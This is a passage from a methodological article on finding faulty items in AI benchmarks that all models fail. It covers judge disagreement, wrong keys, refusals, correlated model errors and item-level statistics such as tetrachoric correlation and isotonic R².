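A mathematician on the team read all 4,428 problems twice. The team edited 647 (14.6%), mostly to repair broken formulas and restore missing information, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for a grader that compares a final answer with a key. Of these 247, 115 require a proof, 61 rely on an image, 54 require an estimate and 25 should be deleted, with some problems in more than one group. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems.

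Two language models then graded the same answers: Omni-Judge, a low-cost model that Omni-MATH's builders had trained for this purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

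Gemini ranks first with one judge and third, just behind GPT-5, with the other. GPT-5's two scores are one point apart, but the judges disagreed about 338 of its 4,181 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. So two graders can give a model nearly the same score and still produce quite different lists of failures.

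Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements and found dataset faults in 14, usually a wrong or incomplete key. Leaving those out, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, so the other judge is the one to believe when the two differ. That figure isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate, because the two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, and the audit covered neither those nor the other models' answers.

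Omni-Judge's usual mistake was failing to recognise that two expressions are equal. It rejected (3 + √93)/6 where the key had 1/2 + √93/6. Other equalities are much less obvious. One key gives the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, while GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are always equal, but two mathematicians worked with several language models to confirm it.

The gap between the judges was widest on the hardest problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini lower than GPT-5 mini did, by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter and 12 points on the hardest. This is a problem for lists of shared failures, which consist largely of hard questions. But on the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge scored GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking higher than GPT-5 mini did. A wrongly accepted answer may therefore have kept an item off the list, so items with just one or two accepted answers need regrading as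 well as the failed ones.

A better grader doesn't fix a wrong key, and may even make the item look worse. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave an infinite family, which is correct: (9, 2), for example, works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because it was instructed to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted it for the bad reason that the family includes the key's four pairs. The flawed item should go to the reviewers, and it does with GPT-5 mini, the more careful judge, but Omni-Judge would have made it look solved.

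Neither judge could handle unanswerable questions. For 28 of the 61 problems that rely on an image, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing figure or other information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. An evaluator can find such cases in a few minutes by searching the failed responses for statements that information is missing.

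### Answers that never reached the grader

Many graders use a program to pick out the final answer, and the program can miss it. Yuan and colleagues asked the models to put the answer in a marked box, and flagged every question where the program found an answer in fewer than half of the responses. A low rate may mean the models ignored the format or ran out of space before answering.

Length limits are a particular risk with models that reason at length before answering. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yuan and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5, which had no limit in Ballon and colleagues' test, used 31,296 tokens of reasoning on a single counting problem. Under the smaller limit it would have stopped without an answer, if the limit includes reasoning. (Omni-Judge marked its answer wrong anyway. The problem asked for an estimate,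 and by the contest's own rule GPT-5's was worth 18.44 points out of 20.)

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty reasoning, counts finished but wrong answers separately from cut-off and badly formatted ones. A list of shared failures needs to do the same. If a response was cut off, a rerun with a higher limit will show whether the model was close to an answer or repeating itself without making progress.

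### Refusals

Refusals distort the list most on hazardous subjects, where they are common and where people most need to know what the models can do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The evaluation company Vals AI measured 93.18% when another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If refusals counted as failures and every model in the panel were similarly cautious, over a third of the benchmark could look like shared failures.

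If refused questions go to a fallback model, the recorded answer may not come from the model named in the results. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), another evaluation company, found that the fallback model took over in about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, mostly science questions. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the fallback model produced about 4% of output tokens, which can't be compared directly with the 8% of tasks.

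Leaving out refused questions also skews the sample. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences. Scores based only on the sequences Opus 4.8 agreed to screen would cover 29 toxin stand-ins and 82 harmless sequences.

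Which questions count as failed by every model also depends on the models chosen. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which used prompts about biological research, Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, and its refusals had hardly any relation to how hazardous the prompt was. Adding one model that rarely refuses can therefore take many questions off the list, though a less capable model may get them wrong.

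The safest approach is to treat a refusal as a missing attempt and set a minimum number of real attempts per item. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for biology-agent tasks, correcting accuracy for refusals and marking results as unreliable when a model refused at least half of its runs. If every model refused an item every time, the item belongs on a separate list, because its results give no evidence about ability.

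It also helps to know whether the model itself refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filters, technical errors and runs that produced nothing. It found that refusals varied between runs of the same test, so a repeat attempt may get an answer.

### What to record and publish

These checks are only possible if the evaluator has kept the evidence. For each failed item, that means:

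| Record | What it helps to find |
| --- | --- |
| The original question and key, and the exact text sent to the model | Missing figures, broken formulas, lost options |
| The model's version and developer, and whether a fallback model answered | Panels with too many similar models, answers credited to the wrong model |
| Tools, reasoning effort and length limit | Failures that a rerun under better conditions might remove |
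| Every full response, with the answer that the program extracted | Extraction errors, complaints about missing information |
| How each attempt ended: answer, refusal, provider block, cut-off or technical error | Attempts that shouldn't count |
| The grader's name and version, its verdict and its reasons | Equivalent answers marked wrong |
| The number of real attempts and of matches with the key | Weak evidence of failure, lucky guesses |

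Evaluators produce nearly all of this during a normal run but publish only a single percentage. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should also publish the items, test conditions, responses and individual scores in a common format. Its OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Releasing this data doesn't require running the models again, but someone has to convert and check it, and someone has to pay to maintain a shared archive.

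Such data is missing for CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 challenges. The physics auditors tested it on 56 of these before repairing any questions, using their own reference answers and grading, and measured 82.6%. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, so the difference must come largely from how the two groups tested the model or graded its answers. But the auditors couldn't count the grader errors, because the published results don't show which challenges were marked wrong and the official answers are not public.

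The main objection to publishing questions and answers is that they end up in training data. This is a serious problem for studying shared failures, because a model that has memorised a wrong key is marked right, and the item drops off the list. The position paper suggests holding back some items, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. A private benchmark could take the smaller step of publishing each model's right and wrong marks under anonymous item numbers. Outsiders could then count the shared failures and see how the list changes with the choice of models, without seeing any questions or answers. Finding out why the models failed would still require access to the questions and responses, which will probably have to stay restricted for hazardous subjects.

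## What the models answer instead of the key

After the evaluator has regraded the responses and set aside refusals and cut-off answers, each remaining item has a set of answers marked wrong. The models may all give the same answer, split between two, or disagree completely. These answers are quick to read, and their pattern gives a first indication of whether the cause is a wrong key, unclear wording or real difficulty.

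### Agreement, splits and scatter

A wrong-answer consensus means that many models give the same answer and it differs from the key. This casts doubt on the key, because models that can solve a question reach the same answer. For example, if the key lists 20 as the number of edges on a dodecahedron, every capable model will answer 30. But models also agree when they fall for the same trap or read an ambiguous question the same way. If they all name Tbilisi as the largest city in Georgia and the key lists "Atlanta", both answers are defensible.

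A split between two answers often points to the wording. Suppose a question asks how many days there are from 1 March to 10 March. Half the models answer 9 and half answer 10, depending on whether they count both ends, while the key is 8 because whoever wrote it counted only the days in between. Each answer is correct for its reading of the question. A split can also mean that the key is wrong and only half the models can solve the question. On four-option questions, it may just be chance. If twelve models guess at random among the three options that aren't the key, two of those options get at least five votes each 17% of the time. It therefore helps to check whether the responses contain two readings of the question. If a single model switches between them from one attempt to the next, the wording is probably at fault.

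When models give many different answers to a question, the question is usually hard. If a dozen models multiply two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator, for example, each will get a different digit wrong. The key to a hard question can still be wrong, though. Models may also be guessing because the question depends on a figure they never received.

On real benchmarks, models that miss the same question do anything from scattering across the wrong answers to all picking the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in its panel got wrong. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. The actual share varied across questions, spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, with no gap that would separate suspicious questions from merely difficult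 ones.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose twelve models answer a four-option question, none of them picks the key, and eight or more pick the same other option. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the key is wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | key wrong) / P(agreement | key right)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the share of shared failures that have wrong keys, which is usually well above the share of wrong keys in the whole benchmark. The example below uses 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

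If the key is wrong and each model finds the true answer 90% of the time, at least eight of the twelve will agree 99.6% of the time. If the key is right, the result depends on how the errors fall. When they fall evenly on the three other options, the chance that one of these draws eight or more models is

3 × Σ C(12, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(12−k), for k from 8 to 12, which is 0.056

The table compares this with two cases in which one wrong option is tempting.

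| If the key is right and no model picks it | Chance that eight or more agree | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the key is wrong, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fall evenly on three options | 5.6% | 18 | 82% |
| One option draws 60% of the models | 44% | 2.3 | 36% |
| One option draws 80% of the models | 93% | 1.1 | 21% |

The same observation can therefore be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how many hard questions have a tempting wrong option. Such questions are overrepresented in a list of shared failures. Twelve models that guess evenly among four options all miss the key only 3% of the time, because at least one usually guesses it. If each model instead has an 80% chance of picking a tempting wrong option and otherwise guesses evenly among the other three, all twelve miss the key 44% of the time. Even if only one hard question in ten has such an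 option, these questions make up about 60% of the correctly keyed ones that all twelve models miss, and the likelihood ratio is below 2.

The calculation also assumes that the models err independently. If the twelve models are six pairs of near-identical ones, eight matching answers count as only four independent answers out of six. Evenly spread errors produce that much agreement 30% of the time, which cuts the ratio from 18 to about 3.

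A threshold of eight also discards some information, because it treats eight matching answers the same as twelve. Under the same assumptions, all twelve models agree 28% of the time if the key is wrong and 7% of the time if a tempting wrong option draws 80% of the models, a ratio of 4. The difference disappears if the tempting option is as attractive as a true answer would be.

### The 107 medical questions

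The largest test of this kind on recent models is the medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, published in November 2026. They gave their 3,076 questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers, with the sampling temperature at zero. All twelve models missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. If the errors had been spread evenly over the available options, we would expect about 20 such questions.

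Most of those 20 would come from PubMedQA, a benchmark in which models judge whether the abstract of a medical paper supports a conclusion. The only answers are yes, no and maybe, so a model that misses the key has two left to choose from. If twelve models pick between those two at random, at least eight will agree 39% of the time. PubMedQA supplied 42 of the 107 questions. Another 48 came from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, and the other 17 came from two sets modelled on the American licensing exam.

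Nananukul and Kejriwal found three recurring situations among the questions. In some MedMCQA questions, typing errors had corrupted the options. In others, the most natural reading led to the models' answer. In PubMedQA, much depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke on its own. The key's answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Another question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, so nobody could work out the answer from the text, yet the models still agreed on one. Agreement among models can therefore reveal a faulty question without showing that their answer is right.

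To find out how many keys were bad, Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 questions. These were the 107 shared failures, 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve models had solved. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key in shuffled order, without knowing which group a question came from or what the models had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each flagged key, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

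| Group | Questions | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit found fault with 61% of the shared failures, 13% of the questions that divided the leading models, and none of the solved ones. But it called the key wrong or outdated on only 19 of the 107 medical questions, or 18%. On the other 46 questions it faulted, the key was usually one of several defensible answers.

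The flag was upheld for 59 of the 94 questions with strong agreement. In 45 of these, the second reviewer's answer matched the models' answer. In the other 14, the reviewer rejected the key but did not reach the models' answer, so the audit supports the models' answer on only 48% of the 94.

That leaves 35 questions on which at least eight models agreed with one another and the audit still upheld the key. Some are probably shared mistakes, where most of the panel chose the same tempting wrong option. On others the audit may have missed a bad key, perhaps because the auditor could see the key while choosing its own answer, which may have biased it towards the key. The second reviewer was told to defend the key, but this can't explain many such misses, since that reviewer overturned only three flags among all 107 shared failures.

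The audit flagged 6 of the 13 questions without strong agreement (46%), compared with 63% of the 94 with strong agreement. If the audit's verdicts are correct, eight or more models agreed on 91% of the flawed questions (59 of 65) and 83% of the sound ones (35 of 42). This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.09, about the same as with a tempting option that draws 80% of the models. Thirteen questions are too few to measure the ratio well, but these results don't suggest a ratio anywhere near 18. Agreement could do little to distinguish flawed questions from sound ones in this set because nearly every shared failure showed strong agreement.

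No clinician has confirmed Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts that 19 keys are wrong and 46 are debatable. The study's one outside expert, a veterinarian, checked only the grading of 50 open-ended answers. Claude may also share mistakes with the twelve models, in which case a flag would only repeat their error. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions as needing review and have released them for clinicians to check.

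### Two wrong keys in a statistics exam

*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) reports a small classroom case that includes the human check the medical study lacks. The researchers went back to the original exam materials for the questions that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly, and confirmed the two wrong keys mentioned earlier. One was the misordered list of sampling methods. The other was for a question that offered several kinds of inference, where the key was "neither type of inference" but the right answer was inference to a population.

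Some of the keys that stood belonged to questions that depended on an earlier question's result. For these, it helps to read the full responses as well as the chosen letters, because one response that requests the missing information is more useful than fourteen definite answers. Some models responded that they couldn't reach a conclusion, including GPT-5 on 19% of the multiple-choice questions and Claude 3.7 on 16%, while Grok 4.3 always gave a definite answer. When a question can't be answered, a panel of models like Grok 4.3 produces guesses that look scattered, or look like consensus if one option seems the natural default.

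The case is too small to estimate a rate. It also doesn't cover wrong keys that two or more models happened to match, since nobody rechecked those questions. But the method takes little effort, and it found two definite errors that would otherwise have lowered the models' scores.

### How often models make the same mistake

The likelihood ratio falls towards 1 if models often share mistakes on questions with correct keys. Ding (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student used their own prompts to ask models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a set of questions, repeating each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

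GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer to a GPQA question even when the prompts differed. On 77% of the entries (one student's results for one question), at least 80% of its answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. Ding called a question confidently wrong if at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were correct. By this definition, 50% of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one student, and 28% were for every student who ran them, though on average only two or three students ran each question with a given model.

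Those 28% amount to about 51 of the 182 questions that the students gave GPT-4.1. Wrong keys can explain only a minority of them, because Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model scored 93%, missing about 14 of the full set of 198. Unless these models had memorised the answers, they worked out the keyed answer to at least 37 of the 51 questions, so GPT-4.1 was repeating its own mistakes on those.

Models from different companies making the same error is more worrying than one model repeating itself, so Ding ran three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 had answered. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both failed, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. To estimate chance agreement, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions while keeping each model's preferences for particular letters. The shuffled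 answers agreed 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 50% to 71% for the real ones. The difference was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models missed the same six questions, including one where the key is B and every model answered D. These numbers are small, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, so part of the overlap may come from bad keys.

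Two larger studies from 2025 measured the overlap on older models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often every pair of models on two public leaderboards gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
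| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. On Hugging Face, each of these added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate. Kim and colleagues also found that, even after allowing for company and architecture, pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure called CAPA:

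CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. It rose only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise with accuracy.

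Wrong keys could be part of the reason, because both measures count an answer as an error whenever it differs from the key. Take a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions with 30 wrong keys, and suppose every model gives the true answer on those 30. Two weak models both miss another 300 questions and agree on a third of them by chance. Among their joint failures, they agree on 130 of 330, or 39%. Two strong models both miss only 30 of the correctly keyed questions and agree on 10, so they agree on 40 of 60, or 67%. The strong models are no more alike in their real mistakes, but they make fewer of them, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. CAPA has the same weakness, since two models that answered everything correctly would get a CAPA of 1 on this benchmark.

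It is unclear how much of the measured trend comes from this, but it could be substantial on Helm. That leaderboard uses MMLU, and Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The published correlations are therefore a poor guide to how often models share mistakes on sound questions. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the counts without the flawed questions.

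Newer results suggest that shared mistakes would still be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Hardly any questions were shared failures, since at least one of the 15 models matched the key on 98.4% of them. The best single model scored 90.5%, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15, so it matched the key on some questions where the majority did not. That would be unlikely if bad keys caused most of the agreement, because the majority's answer would then often be better than the key. It seems more likely that tempting options misled most of the models. In the medical study, a vote of all twelve models did no better than the best one.

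In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 GPQA problems, and the researchers judged four of these to be real shared errors. In one, all four models counted the revolutions of an accelerating object in the same way and got 2,500, while the key has 3,536. In another, they named the right chemical product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure that the key requires. Each error came from a habit or assumption the models shared.

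Even some of these four are debatable. On one problem the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the key gives 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. The models were wrong if the problem asked for a value per gram, but if it left the unit open, they were right and the item is flawed. Deciding which is the case requires reading the question, not just looking at the pattern of answers.

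### Letters and open-ended answers

Models can choose the same letter without agreeing on the content of the answer. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer stayed the same in content for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A panel of models that sees the options in one fixed order may therefore agree partly because the models avoid the same letter.

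This bias may be mainly a problem of weaker models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall ability, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, but it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. Shuffling the options between attempts and counting agreement by answer content avoids the problem and takes little extra effort.

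Open-ended questions have no option letters for models to favor, and they allow far more wrong answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If two models guess at random and both miss, the chance that they give the same number is 1 in 999, compared with 1 in 3 on a four-option question. Models do sometimes err in the same direction, but Ding found that confident errors on AIME were often spread across different numbers, with no consistent wrong answer. If most of a panel independently gives 467 where the key has 512, coincidence is not a serious explanation. Either the key or the question's wording is at fault, or the models share a specific mistake.

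Multiple choice also makes shared mistakes easier. Exam writers write wrong options to attract people who make a common error, and those options show the error to every model. If a typing error has removed the correct answer, models have to choose the closest option. Without options, a model would have to produce the error unaided. Questions answered with a word such as "yes" or "maybe" are effectively multiple choice, even if the options aren't printed.

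Models still make shared mistakes when answers are open. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested them on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word to fit three clues. It checked 532 different answers that the grader had rejected and that had each come up at least six times, and found that only three should have been accepted. Many models can independently give the same wrong answer when it fits two of the clues. The figure doesn't carry over directly to shared failures, because these answers had to recur only six times across all the experiments, which is far from a majority of models, and most of the puzzles presumably had sound keys to begin with. But it shows that a repeated answer needs checking before anyone changes a key.

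An evaluator can get some of the benefit of open answers from a multiple-choice item by asking the question again without the options. If the models still arrive at the same non-key answer, neither letter preferences nor the list of options can be responsible. The key may still be wrong if they no longer agree, because models often fail to produce answers that they could have recognised. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that withholding the options lowered average accuracy from 82% to 51% on the three benchmarks where they tried it. Some questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", make no sense without the options.

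## Statistics from the full range of weak and strong models

An evaluator can also judge an item by which models get it right. On a sound item, success should become more common as models get stronger, so a key that only weak models match is suspect. A program can check thousands of items this way without anyone reading the answers. But the check doesn't work when every model fails an item. The marks are then all zeros, and their correlation with model strength is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

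Land and Bikel (2026) ran into this problem in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which used 20,986 items and 114 models. Before fitting their statistical model, they removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these were items that all the models got right. They examined the smaller all-wrong group separately, since unanimous disagreement with the key already casts doubt on it.

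When every leading model misses an item, their scores on it don't vary, so the evaluator needs another source of variation to use statistics. Weaker or older models may match the answer key where the leading models all miss it. Repeated attempts may produce an occasional match, and the probabilities behind a model's answers vary even when its final answer doesn't. The evaluator should use the weaker models only for the statistics, so that a lucky guess by one of them doesn't remove an item from the list of shared failures.

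### The item-rest correlation

The simplest of these statistics compares each model's mark on one item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with its score on all the other items:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here x is a model's mark on the item, s is its score on the other items, and the bars denote averages over the models. If the score includes the item itself, the result is the item-total correlation, which is almost the same on a long benchmark. The table shows six invented models and two items.

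| Model | Score on the other items | Hard item with a right key | Item with a wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| F | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Item-rest correlation | | 0.83 | −0.62 |

Two of the six models match each key, so the items look equally difficult. The correlation separates them because one item's matches come from weaker models and the other's from stronger ones. But six models are far too few for a firm conclusion. Two matches can fall among six models in 15 ways, and two of those give a correlation of −0.62 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result 13% of the time.

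If the evaluator had tested only D, E and F, all three would have failed the item with the wrong key, and the evaluator could not have computed a correlation for it. Adding A, B and C makes the correlation computable, but it will be negative whatever the reason for the shared failure, because only models with below-average scores can match the key. For example, if the key is right, the question is too hard for all six models, and A happens to guess the answer, the correlation is −0.65, even lower than for the wrong key.

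For a shared failure, a more useful check is whether weak models match the key more often than they would by guessing. This takes many weak models on a four-option question, since each has a one-in-four chance of matching by luck. If the answer is a long number, even one match is worth investigating, because the weak model may have made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key.

### Comparing items in pairs

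Other statistics compare an item with each of the other items in turn and combine the results. For two items, let a be the share of models that get both right, b the share that get only the first right, c the share that get only the second right, and d the share that get neither. The ordinary correlation between the two rows of marks, known as phi, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

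The tetrachoric correlation assumes that a hidden, continuous score lies behind each mark, and that a model gets an item right when this score exceeds a threshold. The two hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The shares of models that get each item right fix the two thresholds, and ρ is the value that reproduces a:

a = P(L₁ > τ₁ and L₂ > τ₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the hidden scores, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds. If 40 of 100 models get both items right, 40 get neither, 10 get only the first, and 10 get only the second, φ is 0.60 and ρ is 0.81. The tetrachoric correlation, ρ, is higher because it corrects for the information lost in reducing a score to right or wrong. It is unstable in small panels. In the table of six models, for example, no model gets both items right, so a is zero and the estimate is −1.

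Scalability coefficients measure how well an item fits on a single scale with the others. Loevinger's H divides the covariance of two items by the largest value it could have, given how many models solve each one. A related coefficient, Z, compares an item's total covariance with the amount that chance would produce:

Z = √(n − 1) × Σ Cov(X, Xₖ) / √(Σ Var(X) Var(Xₖ))

X is the item's row of marks, Xₖ is the row for another item, the sums run over all the other items, and n is the number of models. A negative Z means models that do well on this item tend to do badly on the others.

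### Why sound items should correlate positively

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive the expected signs from the common habit of reporting one average score per model. They assume that this average contains everything the marks reveal about a model's ability. Two models that each solve 50 of 100 items would then count as equally able, whichever items they solved. Together with the assumption that a model's ability alone links its results on different items, this leads to the Rasch model, a standard model from educational testing:

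P(right) = σ(θ − z)

θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from the introduction. The chance of success rises with ability on every item. If two quantities both rise with ability, their covariance across a group of models cannot be negative. All pairs of items should therefore have correlations of zero or more, and every item should correlate positively with the total score. A wrong key breaks the pattern because stronger models match it less often.

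Correlations between items are zero or more as long as one ability drives all the items and every item's curve rises. The argument therefore doesn't require the full Rasch model, which also makes every curve equally steep and which few people who report an average would defend.

### Fifty flags on each of nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues took published marks from HELM, Stanford's collection of model evaluations, for nine benchmarks totaling 10,097 items. The benchmarks had marks for between 40 models (a set of Thai exams) and 91 models (MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions). On each benchmark they ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious to a reviewer, usually someone with expertise in the subject.

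Reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) on one benchmark, the highest rate among the nine. Some flagged items had plainly wrong answer keys, such as an econometrics key that defines a parsimonious model as one with too many variables. Others had grader errors. On one question in GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Counting grader errors as faults makes a high rate easier to reach. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K items, about 30 were faulty by this broad definition, and about 28 of those had grading problems. A random sample of 50 items from a similar set would include about 15 faulty ones. An evaluator who has already regraded the responses should expect to find fewer faulty items.

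The statistics also miss some faulty items. Truong and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, where an earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Each statistic ranked many of the 88 near the top, but they soon became less frequent further down the ranking, and different statistics missed different items. The audit was also incomplete, since the new review found 16 more faulty items. Seven of the nine benchmarks had no earlier audit, so nobody knows how many faults remain among their unflagged items.

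Precision on GSM8K rose as Truong and colleagues added models, especially larger and newer ones, and drew them from more developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Weak models alone are not enough, because the statistic depends on the contrast with models that can solve the item. The 84% precision is for flags from a whole benchmark. For a list of shared failures it could be higher, because wrong keys are more common there, or lower, because really hard items also get negative correlations when weak models guess.

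### Which statistic finds the faults first

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tested a new statistic, signed isotonic R², against many older ones. For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in one item a never-falling curve can explain from the other, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the relationship. These values are then averaged over the other items. With right-or-wrong marks, the value for a positive pair is φ². The never-falling curve matters more for items with partial credit. If a row of marks has no variation, Hardy and colleagues set the sign to zero, so an item that every model fails scores 0 by convention.

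They compared the statistics by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A random ranking gives 0.5.

| Statistic | High-school maths (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average phi | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
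| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Scalability coefficient Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Estimated difficulty alone | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The choice of statistic hardly matters on GSM8K or the five MMLU subjects, but the new statistic and phi do clearly better on high-school maths. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the test on random samples of 50 models and 200 items, signed isotonic R² had the best average rank. Difficulty alone also does better than chance, which fits the earlier finding that wrong keys are more common among items that models fail.

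Even with an AUC of 0.87, reviewers would have to check many good items to find the bad ones. In a benchmark with 30 bad items among 1,000, an average of about 126 good items (0.13 × 970) would rank ahead of each bad one.

The comparison also isn't fully independent. Hardy and colleagues took their list of bad items from Truong and colleagues and from the earlier audit, which did not cover the five MMLU subjects. For those subjects, the known bad items apparently come from the 50 that the tetrachoric correlation had flagged. Bad items outside the 50 count as good, which favours the tetrachoric correlation and any statistic that ranks items similarly.

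Land and Bikel went further and fitted a curve to each item:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Ability θ and difficulty b play the same roles as before, and a is the steepness of the curve. Very weak models match the key at rate c and very strong ones at rate d. Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each item twice, first with d fixed at 1 and then with d fixed at 0. They flagged items where the second curve fitted better and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

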